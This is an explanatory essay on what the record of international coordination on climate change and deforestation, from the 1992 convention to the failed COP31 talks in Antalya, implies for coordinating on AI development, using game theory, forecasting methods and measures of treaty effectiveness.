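# Climate, Forests and AI: What Past International Coordination Says About Coordinating on AI Development

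## Collective problems between states, and what is being inferred from them

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and have negotiated over greenhouse gases ever since. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries binding emission targets, whereas every party sets its own target under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments have also repeatedly promised to curb deforestation, the lasting conversion of forest to farmland or other uses. Most people who follow these efforts think the results have been poor.

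Some people want states to slow, limit or jointly supervise the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A common reply is that states have coordinated poorly on climate and forests, so they will probably coordinate poorly on AI. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes a version of this argument in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security. He lists the world's poor handling of collective problems, with climate as the main example, as one of three obstacles to governing AI.

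The reply assumes that coordination on climate and forests has gone badly and that AI is the same sort of problem, and each claim needs its own evidence. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* supports the second claim by arguing that in both cases many parties contribute to the problem, restraint means giving something up, and it takes government action, up to and including international agreements, to make everyone stop. If either claim is false, the argument fails, but that would leave open whether coordination on AI will succeed.

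The inference is also only about what is likely. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) treats the same climate record as a reason to start negotiating binding AI agreements sooner.

### Public goods and free riding

A stable climate is a global public good because every country benefits from it, including those that did not help pay for it. This tempts countries to free ride, or benefit from others' efforts while contributing little or nothing. Suppose there are two countries, A and B, and that cutting emissions costs a country 6 but each cut brings a benefit of 4 to each country. Country A's net gain comes first in each cell.

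| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not cut** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 4 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A loses 2 by cutting and gets 0 by not cutting. So A does better by not cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with 0 when each could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

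A promise alone does not help, because a country still gains 2 by breaking it. Within a country, the government could fine anyone who failed to cut, and any fine above 2 would make cutting the better choice. No authority above states can impose such a fine, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. States therefore need a self-enforcing agreement, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists' models suggest that such agreements are hard to reach when much is at stake.

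How bad the problem is depends on how much of the benefit of a state's restraint returns to that state, and on how many states share the rest. If each cut brought 7 to the country that made it, both countries would cut without a treaty. If the original total benefit of 8 were spread over 200 countries, each country would get back 0.04 from a cut that cost it 6. Patt, Rajamani and colleagues (2022) make a milder version of this point in *International cooperation*, a chapter of the latest full assessment by the UN's climate science panel: countries may cut emissions on their own, even ambitiously, but they would cut further and faster as part of a cooperative agreement.

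Anarchy, meaning the lack of a world government, is also a weaker explanation of failure than it seems. In *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011), the political scientist Oran Young reviewed three decades of research on regimes (treaties and the institutions around them). He found that anarchy matters little when the parties have no incentive to cheat, when the regime can work without most of them complying, or when something other than sanctions gives them good reason to comply. Generally friendly states have done badly at conserving Atlantic tuna, while the leading powers built a successful regime for Antarctica at the height of the Cold War. National governments have courts and police, yet they often fail to solve environmental problems inside their own borders.

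Patt and colleagues report research by Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) that puts the main barrier to climate policy within countries, in the conflict between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. Free riding may therefore not be what held climate policy back. If free riding was the cause, the lesson carries over to AI to the extent that AI has payoffs like those in the table. If domestic conflict was the cause, the lesson depends on who in each country would lose from limits on AI and how much political weight they have.

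### Forecasting from past cases

Using climate coordination to predict AI coordination is a rough form of reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class), finds the share that had the outcome being predicted (the base rate), and adjusts that rate for whatever is unusual about the new case. This guards against focusing on the details of one's own project and forgetting how such projects usually go. The method works best in areas like railway construction, where a planner can look up the delays on hundreds of earlier lines.

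Climate and forests are only two cases. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on how people misuse the idea of an outside view, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) reserves the term "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, "climate went badly, so AI will" is an analogy. It may still be a good one, but forecasters' success with larger samples does not make it more credible. One reader of the essay later objected that looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms are different ways of thinking, and that distinguishing them is useful even when the patterns are loose.

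Two cases can settle little about the prospects for coordination on AI, as Laplace's rule of succession illustrates. The rule assumes no prior knowledge of the success rate and, after *s* successes in *n* cases, puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If climate and forests count as two failures, the chance of success on AI is 1/4. Young names three regimes that are widely regarded as effective, those for the ozone layer, Antarctica and the Rhine. Adding them raises the chance to 4/7 (about 57%), and adding the regime against desertification, which he counts as a failure, lowers it to 1/2. The estimate changes with the choice of cases, without any new information about AI.

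The estimate therefore depends mostly on which reference class is chosen, and base rates can't settle that choice. *Multitudinous outside views*, another essay on forecasting, observes that one first needs some idea of which cases are similar, and that this idea has to come from somewhere else. Forecasters call it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument picks the class that suits it. Base rates are still useful, because people who ignore them tend to fall back on intuition, which can easily be worse. But the claim that the cases are similar needs separate support.

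Researchers disagree about whether states coordinate better when the stakes are higher. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes a recurring argument with more optimistic colleagues. They say that climate change will make the world only a few percent worse off and that states would do better on a problem with really big stakes. He answers that states do not seem to have handled nuclear weapons noticeably better than lesser problems. If the optimists are right, climate change belongs in a different class from a technology that could kill very large numbers of people, but if Shlegeris is right, the size of the stakes matters little in choosing a class.

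### Four measures of success

A base rate also depends on what counts as success. People judge treaties by at least four measures, often without saying which: whether states signed, whether they complied, whether the treaty changed their behavior, and whether the problem went away.

The Kyoto Protocol's record differs on each, so people can cite it as a success or a failure and have their facts right. It drew wide support, but the United States never ratified it, which in Perlo's view essentially defeated its aim of capping emissions. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part from 2008 to 2012 complied, though nine emitted more than they had committed to and relied on the protocol's flexibility mechanisms, such as trading in carbon units. On changed behaviour, Patt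 and colleagues credit Kyoto with "measurable and substantial avoided emissions". But global emissions were still rising in 2019, according to the IPCC, the same UN panel.

Compliance is the easiest of these to misread. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding did harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her own orchestras probably switched to easier pieces.

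States choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating something they expect to break. High compliance may therefore only mean that the treaties required little. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most treaties are shallow and need little enforcement, and that deeper ones would need much more. *Do treaties constrain or screen?*, a later study of the same selection problem, found that the legal commitment it examined did little to constrain states after accounting for the factors that lead them to sign.

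Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, worked out a score that takes the counterfactual into account, and Young writes it as

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

where AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result for all parties together. A score of 0 means that the regime made no difference, and 1 means that it achieved everything possible.

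Suppose pollution would be 100 without a treaty and the optimum is 40. Under one treaty, the limit is 95 and states emit 94. They all comply, but they achieve only 6 of the 60 units of reduction needed to reach the optimum, a score of 0.1. Under another treaty, the limit is 50 and states emit 64. They break the limit but achieve 36 of the 60 units, a score of 0.6. Ranking the two treaties by compliance would put the less effective one first.

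The weak point of the score is NR, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or projecting the trend from before it, and admit that both are crude. Much of the disagreement over whether treaties work is about the value of NR. Young notes that quantitative case studies, mostly by economists, tend to find that states would have made many of the cuts anyway, even for ozone. Detailed case studies by political scientists tend to credit the regimes.

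The base rate depends as much on how success is measured as on which class of cases is chosen. In a set of 37 cases that Young cites, half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. The number of cases also depends partly on definition, because the researchers counted components of regimes separately.

### What coordination on AI could mean

People who say that states will or will not "coordinate on AI" mean very different things by that phrase, and the climate record is relevant to each meaning in a different way.

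Agreeing on shared principles is an undemanding form of coordination, and states have already done it for AI. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, unanimously adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the aim of "interoperability", which means getting different national rules to work together. Suppose two countries each require safety tests before a company may sell an AI system. If they accept the same test, companies run it once, and neither government gains much by switching to another. The table above does not describe this situation. Downs and colleagues would call it a coordination game, in which the parties mainly need to settle on the same choice and have little reason to cheat afterwards. Failure to cut emissions is weak evidence about whether states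 can agree on shared standards.

Under incident reporting, governments or companies would tell one another when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. A report can embarrass whoever files it or give away secrets, but reporting does not require anyone to stop building anything. The climate record is fairly encouraging here. Patt and colleagues find that Kyoto built countries' capacity to account for their greenhouse gases, and Young thinks people often overlook how much regimes achieve by producing shared knowledge. Rising emissions, which pessimists point to, are the part of the record least relevant to a proposal of this kind.

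Chesterman proposes red lines that would ban weaponised or uncontainable AI. The proposal also includes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology with states that agree not to weaponise it.

The most demanding version is a verified limit on training, the computing-heavy process that produces an AI model. States would agree not to train models above a certain size, or to stop training for a time, and each would need a way to check that the others had complied. Chesterman sees an attraction in regulating hardware because inspectors can examine chips but not intentions. Such a limit would be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would require states to give up models they would otherwise have built. If the similarity claim holds anywhere, the record of emission cuts counts most heavily against this proposal.

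Some proposals for restraint hardly involve states. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among those racing to build more powerful AI while warning of its dangers, and asks what exactly would stop these four from agreeing to pause. The obstacles may include investors, competitors or governments that want the technology. But an agreement among four company heads is a much smaller undertaking than a treaty among nearly two hundred states, so the history of climate negotiations is poor evidence about whether it could work.

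## Fossil fuels: what governments agreed and what emissions did

The climate agreements made since 1992 differ greatly in what they require. The table shows what governments agreed to in each one and the world's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from fossil fuels that year. The emissions figures come from the historical series of the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who estimate emissions every year. They put the uncertainty at 5% either way (one standard deviation), or nearly 2 billion tonnes at today's level. "COP" is the yearly conference of the parties to the 1992 convention.

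| Agreement | What governments undertook on emissions | Fossil CO2 that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | Developed countries would aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 | 23 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Developed countries would meet binding targets in 2008–2012 | 24 |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Countries would list voluntary pledges | 32 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every party would submit a pledge of its own choosing every five years | 35 |
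| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | A call to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels | 38 |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | Nothing new on fossil fuels | 38 |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | No overall decision | 38 |

Emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1992, but no agreement in the table required all the large emitters to make a particular cut. Kyoto came closest, but it set no targets for China or India and never bound the United States. Governments therefore broke few treaties but agreed to many undemanding ones, as one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements.

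### Targets, then pledges

Governments agreed in the 1992 convention to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a dangerous level, but did not say what that level was. Developed countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. As a group they met this aim, but mainly because industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. American emissions grew by about 15% over the decade.

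Kyoto's binding limits averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. Most of the growth in emissions then came from countries without limits, above all China. The world's fossil emissions rose from about 25 billion tonnes in 2000 to more than 33 billion in 2010, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, of the Global Carbon Project's latest report. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin, so it gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw, and it left without penalty. Estimates differ on how far Kyoto lowered emissions in the countries that stayed.

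Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa led the drafting of a short accord in the final hours. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, refused to accept it, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord instead of adopting it. The accord included a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to choose their own pledges. Governments formally adopted most of its contents a year later in Cancún, and in Paris they made self-chosen pledges the basis of a treaty.

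The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each must submit a national climate pledge (formally a nationally determined contribution, or NDC) every five years, and each pledge is expected to go further than the last. Parties must also report their emissions and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting their pledges. They are not legally required to meet them, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

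Many governments have not met even their duty to submit pledges on time. By September 2025, only 60 countries, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced pledges for 2035, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that most of the pledges arrived well behind schedule.

### Naming fossil fuels

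For most of their history, the COPs' main decisions did not mention fossil fuels, which cause most of the warming. That changed in Glasgow in 2021 and, more fully, in Dubai in 2023, where governments called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The call includes a global aim of net-zero emissions by 2050, but it does not set a deadline or a share of the effort for any country. Governments did not agree to phase out fossil fuels, although some press reports say they did.

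More than 80 countries wanted COP30, in Belém, Brazil, to build on the Dubai call. Bardsley (2025) reported in *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment* that the final document instead asked governments to act while "taking into account" earlier decisions, including Dubai's. The Brazilian president of the talks, André Corrêa do Lago, promised two road maps, one on fossil fuels and one on deforestation. Both were to be written outside the formal decision, with slightly fewer than half of the countries signed up.

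*COP30 wrap* (Hurley, Ainger and colleagues, 2025) lists China, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that would accept no new obligation on fossil fuels. The United States sent nobody to the summit. At preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026, delegates could not agree to send the next summit any record of progress on many agenda items, according to IISD's *Progress hard to find at 2026 Bonn Climate Change Conference* (2026).

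### How the Antalya talks ended without a deal

Governments never agreed on a voting rule for the COP, so they decide by consensus. The president of the conference judges whether an objection is serious enough to prevent agreement. This is somewhat looser than the usual summary, which the news agency AFP gives in Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*, that any one of nearly 200 countries can block a decision. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the talks adopted the main decisions over Bolivia's open objection. A president can overrule a small country on its own in this way, but is unlikely to try the same with the European Union (EU) or Saudi Arabia.

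At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the dispute was over the cover decision, a non-binding political statement of a summit's overall result. allAfrica's *COP31 Verdict*, which is sympathetic to campaigners for a phase-out, reports that the first draft named fossil fuels and that the Arab Group and Russia rejected it. By 19 November, a second draft no longer mentioned them.

*Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Saudi delegates insisted that the document leave out fossil fuels and support carbon capture (trapping CO2 from power stations and factories). Germany convened a coalition that wrote to the presidency, with the backing of around 130 countries, insisting that the document mention the transition away from fossil fuels. The EU's climate commissioner said the outcome would be a good deal or no deal.

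In its last draft, the presidency recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety" but did not mention fossil fuels, Hindustan Times' *No deal* reported. At the closing session on 22 November, the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft. Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister presiding, announced that there was no consensus and that the conference had not adopted the text. The summit had overrun by more than 44 hours, a record.

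Participants disagree about who was to blame:

- Negotiators from Europe, small island states, Latin America, Asia and Africa told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had led the resistance and had unusually easy access to the presidency. The presidency denied favouring anyone.
- Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade.
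- Officials from poorer countries blamed rich ones for refusing to commit money. Dinakar (2026), in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, reports that a $120 billion provision for adaptation (coping with the effects of warming) disappeared from the draft. The EU's climate commissioner had declared talks on new climate finance "dead in the water" before many delegates arrived, though he later denied that the summit had failed over finance.

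These accounts come from people describing their opponents, often anonymously, or defending their own conduct, and no public evidence confirms or refutes the presidency's claim about the Saudi concession. Some of the conflict between the accounts arises because they describe different stages, the drafting and the final session. Saudi Arabia and Russia kept fossil fuels out of the draft, and the EU and its allies then rejected it. Either side could have had an agreement by accepting the other's wording. India, speaking for a group of developing countries that includes China and Saudi Arabia, had reservations about the last draft but was prepared to go ahead with it.

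The objectors to the fossil-fuel wording also gave reasons. Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit* reports a Russian warning that cutting supply faster than demand could cause shortages and price shocks. Saudi Arabia argued that countries should choose among all available solutions according to their circumstances. A large oil exporter would lose directly from a successful phase-out, whatever other countries do. Free riding describes this position poorly, because a free rider wants other countries to cut emissions.

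The consensus rule explains only part of the failure, since governments adopted the Paris Agreement and the Dubai call under the same rule. Several negotiators told Reuters that the difference in Antalya was the lack of active American engagement and of the close US-China coordination that had helped produce earlier compromises. The president of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, called the result a failure of political leadership rather than of the Paris Agreement, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*.

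Governments agreed on many other matters. The presidency counted 36 agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts 46 decisions. Governments moved a fund for adaptation fully under the Paris Agreement, adopted guidance on international carbon markets, and extended a programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition. They could not agree to extend the programme on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to that decision, according to an Indian think tank whose account appears in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). So governments agreed more easily on institutions and procedures than on emissions cuts and large sums of money.

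### Leaving the agreements and going around them

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021. The second took effect in January 2026, the same month President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States was still a party during the Antalya summit.

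Other governments have not followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which is some evidence that the agreement can survive the loss of its largest economy. The withdrawal's direct effect on emissions is harder to judge. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the effect of the American policy reversals in the coming years, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. A year later, UNEP found that American emissions had risen by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country. Higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power caused the rise, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*.

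Some governments have started to work outside the consensus rule. During COP30, Colombia and the Netherlands announced a conference on moving away from fossil fuels, to be held in the Colombian city of Santa Marta in April 2026. The Santa Marta process is a forum for willing governments and not a treaty. Participants do not need Saudi or Russian consent, but they cannot bind Saudi Arabia or Russia. According to Down To Earth, the EU was still citing the process in Antalya as one of the initiatives whose momentum the COP should reflect.

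The Turkish presidency also promoted a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of final energy use from around 23% now to 35% by 2035. Dinakar reports that the head of the UN climate secretariat said countries making up around half of the world economy were going ahead with it. The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean.

### Emissions and expected warming in 2026

UNEP's yearly Emissions Gap Report compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet a temperature goal. Its figures cover all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. In the 2026 edition, UNEP put 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion below 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026). That difference is too small to show whether emissions have peaked. Fossil emissions rose slightly, but land-use emissions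 fell enough to offset the rise, partly because wildfires released less.

UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue. It expects about 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges in full and keep up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their separate net-zero targets, most of which are due decades from now.

The gap between pledged and needed cuts is widest in the near term. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C to a minimum would require cutting emissions 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Fully implemented pledges would cut them by 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035. Even on the path with the least overshoot, warming would reach 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

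It is tempting to line up successive editions of the report and read off a trend in projected warming.

| Edition | Current policies | Pledges carried out in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The right-hand column improves in 2025 and then worsens, but much of this movement reflects the American withdrawal and changes in method and data. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes of method and warned that the coming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves roughly 0.1°C for other countries' new pledges, which is why UNEP said they had "barely moved the needle". A co-author of the 2026 edition attributed its worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

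Removing the American pledge also narrowed the gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would deliver, because UNEP now uses current policies for the United States instead. Apart from that change, governments made little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges.

Emission totals have the same problem. UNEP's current estimates show that emissions fell slightly in 2025, to 58.4 billion tonnes. Comparing that figure with the 57.7 billion tonnes that UNEP's 2025 edition gave for 2024 would wrongly suggest a rise of 0.7 billion tonnes. Datasets also disagree about the direction of change. A database maintained by the EU shows greenhouse gas emissions rising by 0.9% in 2025 to a record 55 billion tonnes (Gratton, 2026, *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025*). A change of less than 1% in a single year is therefore weak evidence for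 or against any agreement.

The Global Carbon Project counts only CO2 and projects the current year. It expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but its range runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so they could increase. Total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation and other land-use changes, are still set to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to a record 43.3 billion. Researchers link the increase partly to peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia during a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that brings drier conditions there.

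These figures also differ between editions. A year earlier, the project put total 2025 emissions at 42.2 billion tonnes and fossil emissions at 38.1 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025). Comparing this year's fossil figure with the one published last year would show a rise instead of the projected fall.

The war in Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for oil from the Gulf, and pushed up prices. Oil emissions are set to fall by 1.9% and gas emissions by 0.3%, while coal emissions rise by 0.6%. In *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (Boston 25 News, 2026), Glen Peters, a co-author of the project's report, says the timing and the type of fuel both point to the war. A shift to clean energy would have made oil emissions level off and then decline slowly, but they were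 rising and then suddenly dropped.

Fossil emissions had fallen only twice before in this century, in the recession of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, and they rebounded both times. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist, expects another rebound once the oil crisis eases, according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

Clean technology also played a part. The project estimates that the yearly emissions avoided through solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will grow by about 0.5 billion tonnes in 2026. That offsets about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising demand would have caused, which is enough to slow the growth but not to make emissions fall. The two causes also reinforced each other. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that China's use of oil for transport fell by 16% in the months after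 supplies from the Gulf were cut, while people travelled more, because they could use electric vehicles and public transport. Without these, the same shock would probably have led to less travel and a larger rebound later.

### What the Paris Agreement changed

Defenders of the Paris Agreement often say that the world was heading for more than 4°C of warming before it and is now heading for less than 3°C. Dinakar repeats a version of this claim, saying that temperatures would have risen by more than 4°C without Paris. That would mean the agreement reduced projected warming by well over 1°C.

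Measuring progress from a very high-emission scenario overstates how far projected warming has fallen. Hausfather and Peters argued in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020) that this scenario, which many studies treated as the default, was becoming less plausible every year, partly because it assumed a huge expansion of coal. According to UNEP, expected warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement was 3°C to 3.5°C. The projection for current policies is 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower, and part of that drop comes from changes in method.

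The projection for current policies also includes only enacted policies and the cost of energy technologies. Paris could lower that projection only by leading governments to adopt policies, or clean technology to become cheaper, sooner than they otherwise would have. Any contribution from the agreement is therefore already part of the contributions of policy and technology.

There is decent evidence that national policies reduce emissions. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) compared 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and found that each new climate law lowered a country's CO2 emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year in its first three years and by 1.79% a year after that. Together, the laws were associated with 5.9 billion tonnes less CO2 in 2016. Nearly all of them predate the Paris Agreement, so countries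 were passing effective laws without it, though the convention and Kyoto may have encouraged some of those laws.

Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, instead looked first for sudden drops in particular sectors' emissions that a statistical model of other countries did not predict, then checked which policies governments had introduced around the same time. They examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022 and could link only some of them to large drops. There were 63 such drops, totalling 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Most of the successes combined several measures, often including a carbon price.

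The second estimate is much smaller mainly because its method detects only abrupt changes, so it would miss a subsidy that slowly builds up a wind industry. The first method can capture gradual effects, but its estimate may also include changes caused by something else, such as the public concern that led legislators to pass the laws. Neither study measures how many of these policies governments adopted because of Paris.

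It is also hard to credit international agreements with making clean technology cheaper. Between 2010 and 2019, the unit cost of solar power fell by 85%, of wind power by 55% and of lithium-ion batteries by 85%, according to the IPCC. Much of this fall came before the Paris Agreement, after governments such as Germany's had subsidised early demand and Chinese manufacturers had built factories on a large scale. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, found that policies to expand the market were an important reason why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. Cheap solar power therefore resulted partly from national policies, which also served industrial and energy-security aims.

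*Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. This total is large enough that it probably covers all clean power, including dams and nuclear plants built decades before the Paris Agreement, so it can be misleading as a measure of recent change. The Global Carbon Project's figure of 0.5 billion tonnes of additional avoided emissions in a year is more useful for that purpose.

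Part of the case that the Paris Agreement failed is that the parties were supposed to strengthen their pledges every five years, but the latest round had little effect on projected warming. A second group of analysts, Climate Action Tracker, found in 2025 that four years of climate policy had hardly changed its projections either. Most of that year's small improvement came from a new treatment of Chinese data, as The Independent's *Relentless rise in carbon pollution from fossil fuels slightly dampens climate-fighting hopes* (2025) reported. Fossil emissions reached a record in 2025, ten years after governments adopted the agreement.

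Supporters answer that Paris worked by changing expectations. If investors believe that governments will restrict fossil fuels, they put more money into clean industries, larger production lowers costs, and lower costs make it easier for the next government to act. A treaty could start this process without forcing anyone to act. UNEP credits Paris with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Net-zero targets are consistent with this account, since they spread widely after governments agreed on a temperature goal that implies them.

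Some trends are consistent with this. According to CSIRO, total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. In the decade to 2025, 40 economies grew while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. But fossil emissions had already nearly stopped growing in 2014 and 2015, before the agreement entered into force, largely because Chinese coal use stopped rising. The expectations argument is also hard to test, because almost any fall in the cost of clean energy after 2015 would seem to support it.

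The evidence is too thin to say what percentage of the progress in cutting emissions is due to the Paris Agreement. National policy and cheaper technology account for most of the visible progress, and much of both was under way before 2015. The direct effect of the latest pledges on warming looks small, at around 0.1°C. Paris may have had a larger indirect effect through investment and net-zero targets, but nobody has measured it well enough to tell whether its role was minor or substantial.

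How much the fall in projected warming tells us about coordination depends on how much of it was due to the Paris Agreement and how much to cheaper technology. In the two-country example earlier, a cut cost a country 6 and brought it a benefit of 4, so neither country would cut alone. If cheaper technology lowers the cost to 3, each country gains by cutting whatever the other does, and they no longer need a treaty. To the extent that projected warming fell this way, the improvement shows that states will cut emissions when cuts become cheap, but it is not evidence that they will agree to bear a cost together. If Paris helped lower the cost, some of the improvement does count as a result of coordination.

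## Deforestation: repeated pledges and the measured loss of forest

Governments have promised several times to halve or end deforestation, but no treaty limits it. Climate negotiators, by contrast, have produced binding treaties.

### Why there is no forest treaty

Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States, Canada and several European governments wanted a binding convention on forests alongside those on climate and biodiversity. Malaysia and India led the developing countries that refused. They argued that forests, unlike the atmosphere, lie inside national borders, and that rich countries had cleared much of their own forest while they industrialised. They said the rest of the world should pay if it wanted tropical forests left standing. Governments settled for a set of Forest Principles that were not legally binding, in which they affirmed each state's sovereign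 right to use its forests for its own development.

Governments kept discussing a convention in UN bodies for years afterwards, and some changed sides. Malaysia came to favour a convention and the United States came to oppose one. In 2007, the UN's members adopted another non-binding agreement on forests.

Both countries in the earlier two-country table were in the same position, but here the payoffs differ. Suppose that clearing a tract of forest earns a country 6, costs it 2 in lost rainfall and soil, and costs the rest of the world 10. The country gains 4 by clearing, so it will not sign a ban that offers nothing in return. But if other countries paid it 7 to leave the forest alone, both sides would be 3 better off. Raising the 7 is difficult because each paying country would rather have the others pay. Free riding is therefore more of a problem among the countries that would pay than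 among those that hold the forests.

Governments have made voluntary pledges on deforestation and mostly missed them. They have never agreed on a binding limit on clearing, so this history cannot show whether they would keep one.

### What governments promised

In the New York Declaration on Forests of 2014, several dozen governments, along with companies and campaign groups, pledged to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and end it by 2030. Brazil did not sign. A year later, all UN member states adopted a target of halting deforestation by 2020 as part of the Sustainable Development Goals. Neither 2020 target was met. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) find in *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use* that global deforestation has hardly changed over the past eight years.

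At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, more than 140 leaders promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. The pledge has now been signed by 143 governments and the EU, which together hold about 90% of the world's forests. It sets no national targets or penalties, and the signatories disagree on what they promised. After the summit, an Indonesian official called the commitment "unfair" and said Indonesia would aim for no net loss, which would let it clear natural forest and offset the lost area by planting trees elsewhere. Brazil's official goal of zero deforestation by 2030 means ending illegal clearing and compensating for legal clearing, according to Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado*.

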